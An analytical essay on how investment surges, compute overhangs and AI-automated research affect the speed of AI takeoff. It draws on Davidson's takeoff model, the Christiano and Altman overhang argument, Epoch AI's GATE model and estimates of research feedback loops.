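A simplified version of the model isolates the effect of human investment by leaving out AI's own contribution to research and the economy. In this version, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year while the share of chips is rising, and by about 0.4 OOMs a year once the share reaches its cap. If the rising share supplies 1 of the 4 OOMs, the other factors have to supply the remaining 3, which takes 7.5 years at 0.4 OOMs a year. Davidson rounds this to 8.

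(Davidson also gives the share's growth as a continuous rate of 72% a year, which means doubling, not tripling. Either way the share reaches its cap well before takeoff ends, so the total time is the same.)

The table extends this example, on the assumptions that takeoff begins 4 OOMs above today's largest run and ends 8 OOMs above it, and that the other factors always grow by 0.4 OOMs a year. The rows differ only in when the largest run's share of the world's chips rises tenfold.

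| When the share rises | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 years |
| Before takeoff | Year 7.5 | Year 17.5 | 10 years |
| During takeoff | Year 10 | Year 17.5 | 7.5 years |

A tenfold rise in investment equals 2.5 years of ordinary growth, so it brings the end of takeoff forward by 2.5 years whenever it happens, but it brings the beginning forward only if it happens before takeoff starts.

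An early investment surge does not make takeoff steeper, whether or not the investment share would have risen without it. If the share would have risen during takeoff anyway, the surge lengthens takeoff from 7.5 years to 10 by starting it earlier, and the end date stays the same. If the share would never have risen, the surge moves takeoff 2.5 years earlier without changing its length.

A wake-up that comes just as takeoff begins makes takeoff steeper, and the effect is larger the further the share can still rise. If the share could rise by 2 OOMs instead of 1, takeoff would last about five years. The effect is also larger when takeoff spans fewer OOMs. Davidson estimates that developers could cross 2 OOMs in two to three years instead of five if a rise in the share supplied one of them.

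He also ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions. Takeoffs of less than a year mostly occurred when a short distance was combined with plenty of room to raise the share, or when AI was already doing much of the research at the start of takeoff. An early surge therefore makes some of the fastest takeoffs less likely, because it uses up the room to raise the share.

The takeoff lengths in the table are too long to serve as forecasts. Davidson's full model adds more bottlenecks, which lengthen takeoff from 8 years to about 12. It then adds AI's contribution to research and the economy, which shortens takeoff to about 5 years. The median across his simulations was about 3 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies an online version, gives 3.6 years.

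Davidson's assumption that software efficiency doubles every two and a half years, a deliberately cautious figure, also looks slow now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses an estimate that efficiency triples every year. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, effective compute would grow by about 1.1 OOMs a year and cross 4 OOMs in three and a half years, even if AI gave researchers no additional help. These faster rates shorten the times in every row of the table, but the timing of the surge still has the same effect.

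### The overhang argument

Paul Christiano made a similar point in a January 2023 post defending his work on RLHF. He argued that if researchers avoided methods that make AI more useful, people would underestimate AI for longer. Progress would be slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once people realised their mistake.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to money, and thought it significantly better for the training run that produces transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion. For example, a company that could raise at most $100 billion could follow a $1 billion run with one a hundred times as expensive, but a $10 billion run with one only ten times as expensive. He also expected most of the useful safety research to happen once researchers had systems that were close to dangerous, which would make a year late in the process worth more than a year early on.

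Sam Altman used the argument to defend OpenAI's pace. In the February 2023 OpenAI blog post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that reaching AGI sooner would probably lead to a slower takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang". He added that a slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem and adapt.

The argument works best if the supply of chips is fixed, because a developer who uses more now has fewer left to add later. But a surge of money also pays for new chip factories. Lovely objects in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that Altman's efforts to obtain more chips contradict his reasoning. A company that worries about an overhang has little reason to enlarge the world's stock of computing power. OpenAI's later commitments, which Altman put at $1.4 trillion, strengthen the objection.

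Suppose that wake-up comes five years before takeoff, and that the share of chips has reached its cap by the time takeoff begins. Hardware research has then been growing faster for five years, so chips improve more quickly throughout takeoff. With Davidson's growth rates, crossing 4 OOMs takes about 8.4 years, instead of the 10 in the simple example. If wake-up and takeoff coincide, it takes 7.5 years. The head start in hardware therefore cancels almost two thirds of the delay implied by the overhang argument, even before counting any extra factories.

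A surge also attracts competitors, which was Oliver Habryka's main worry about ChatGPT. When more developers share the world's chips, the largest single training run stays further below the size those chips would allow. This creates another kind of overhang, because a merger or a government project could later combine the chips. More competitors also make it harder for the leaders to agree to slow down when it matters most. Altman claimed that reaching AGI sooner would make coordination easier, but Lovely thinks this is far from obvious, and the failure of the 2023 call for a pause somewhat supports his doubt.

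An early surge still leaves less time to prepare. In the table, takeoff ends 2.5 years earlier with an early surge than with no surge, and it doesn't last any longer, so governments and safety researchers lose 2.5 years. The overhang argument therefore holds only if the surge would otherwise have happened later, during takeoff.

ChatGPT fits this condition poorly. If GPT-4 would have drawn people's attention to language models a few months later, as Christiano thought, then the surge would have come before takeoff anyway. ChatGPT only made it come slightly earlier, which hardly changes the length of takeoff. The argument would apply to ChatGPT only if investors would otherwise have ignored language models for many years.

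### How much room is left

The overhang argument also depends on how much developers have already raised the largest training run's share of the world's computing. In 2023 Davidson estimated that this share could still rise by 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, but that only 1 to 2 of these would remain by 2030. He expected the share to reach about 10% a few years after wake-up.

A rough calculation suggests that the largest known training run used well under 10% of a year's worldwide AI compute. At the speed DeepSeek achieved when it trained V3, one chip of the H100's generation performs about 10^22 FLOP in a year. The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.6 × 10^29 FLOP a year. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 0.3% of that. Fewer chips were running when xAI trained it, so its share at the time was perhaps 0.5%. Reaching 10% would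 take a run 20 to 30 times larger, or about 1.3 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. But developers have not disclosed the training compute of their latest models, and some of these may have used much larger shares.

Epoch AI looks at developers' total computing instead of single runs, and finds that their room to grow faster than the world's supply could disappear quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. OpenAI's internal forecasts also show rapid growth, with its data centres drawing more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025.

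Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop at that point. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and developers could go on training new models with the computing power they had.

Running out of room to expand would by itself slow takeoff only slightly. If software efficiency triples every year and computing quadruples, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and increases by four orders of magnitude in 3.7 years. If computing only triples each year, that growth takes 4.2 years. A slowdown in chip production would delay takeoff much more. If the world's computing grew by only 50% a year, the same increase would take about six years.

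Total spending therefore matters more than how the leading companies divide up the chips. Davidson assumes that spending switches to a faster path at wake-up and stays there until it reaches a limit. *GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, derives spending from expected returns instead. In it, a single planner divides the economy's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital to maximize the present value of all future consumption.

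In the basic version of *GATE*, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop, so no product launch can come as a surprise. Investment begins as soon as the expected returns justify it, so there is no wake-up in Davidson's sense. In an optional extension, investors are unsure how much computing it takes to automate a given amount of work, and they revise their beliefs as they see results. Epoch AI expects such uncertainty to hold investment back. In this version, ChatGPT's success would be good news that removed some of what held investment back.

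The two models differ on whether a surge driven by perception can reverse. In Davidson's model, investors who become convinced of AI's potential early stay convinced. In the extended version of *GATE*, they keep learning, so disappointing results could lower spending, and further growth depends on further evidence. Shareholders' caution in autumn 2026 fits *GATE* better, while the continued spending after DeepSeek's success and GPT-5's poor reception is closer to Davidson's model. But *GATE* has a single planner acting for the whole economy, with no rivals, so it leaves out the fear of falling behind that seems to explain much of that spending.

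### AI that speeds up its own development

AI can also accelerate progress by helping researchers improve algorithms, even if nobody's opinion of AI changes. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this technological feedback from an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Both work against diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other research leads to a singularity, where growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years. This result follows from the model's assumptions and is not a forecast, since nobody has fully automated software research.

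Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, try to measure how strong the technological feedback is today. They ask whether better AI models speed up research enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

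The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets this term at 1. For the last term, it uses data on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise with training compute. The index gains about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. The condition then holds if one more ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%, because 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15.

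The estimate of that gain is rough because good data is lacking. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

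The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as its source acknowledges, because it comes from a survey of Anthropic's own employees. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Research also speeds up less than engineering does, because experiments take time and computing power.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points, it would be about 17% a point, above the threshold. There are signs that the effect is growing. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's models from 2025. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call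 their calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

Even a feedback loop below the threshold makes an investment surge more powerful. At 9% a point, the loop has a strength of about 0.56 (1 × 0.087 × 6.5). An initial improvement in algorithms then leads to another 0.56 times as large, then to one 0.31 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original. If AI had only doubled productivity, the strength would be 0.28 and the total 1.4. At a strength of 0.8, the total would be 5. The same money therefore buys more progress when AI does more of the research. This is another reason a surge during takeoff steepens it more than a surge long beforehand.

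Bottlenecks could stop this amplification early. Suppose that training a model depends on two processes that each use half of the computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing needed by 45%, and no further improvement to it can bring the cut above 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress is fast while the easy improvements last and then stalls.

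Past improvements in algorithms have also helped large training runs more than small ones. If that continues, AI researchers might find better methods that bring little benefit until someone buys the chips to use them. Progress would then depend on investors even if AI did all the research. But developers may have found methods suited to large runs only because they kept making runs larger. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems might look for other kinds of improvement.

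Perceived usefulness affects takeoff through the economic loop, in which better models bring in money, the money buys chips, and the chips help produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. They do not estimate the loop's strength, which depends on how much a developer's budget grows with each improvement in its models.

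Their formula can still give a rough estimate of the economic loop's strength. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year. If better models caused all of that growth, each ECI point raised revenue by about 8%. Multiplying that by 6.5 gives a strength of about 0.5. The strengths of the two loops add, so their total would be about 1.1, slightly above the threshold that neither reaches alone.

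Both estimates are probably too high. Some of the revenue growth came from customers adopting existing AI, and the figure for research relies on employees' own reports. The economic loop is also slower, because data centres take years to build. But the calculation leaves out spending on experiments, which would add to the total. The research loop alone is not enough to conclude that an acceleration is far away.

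A jump in perceived usefulness could also steepen takeoff through the economic loop, even if the jump came years before takeoff. ChatGPT may have led investors to raise budgets only once. But if it also led them to expect more from every later model, so that each improvement now brings in more money than it would have before 2022, it strengthened the loop. That effect would persist into takeoff, but nobody has yet measured how developers' funding responds to improvements in their models.
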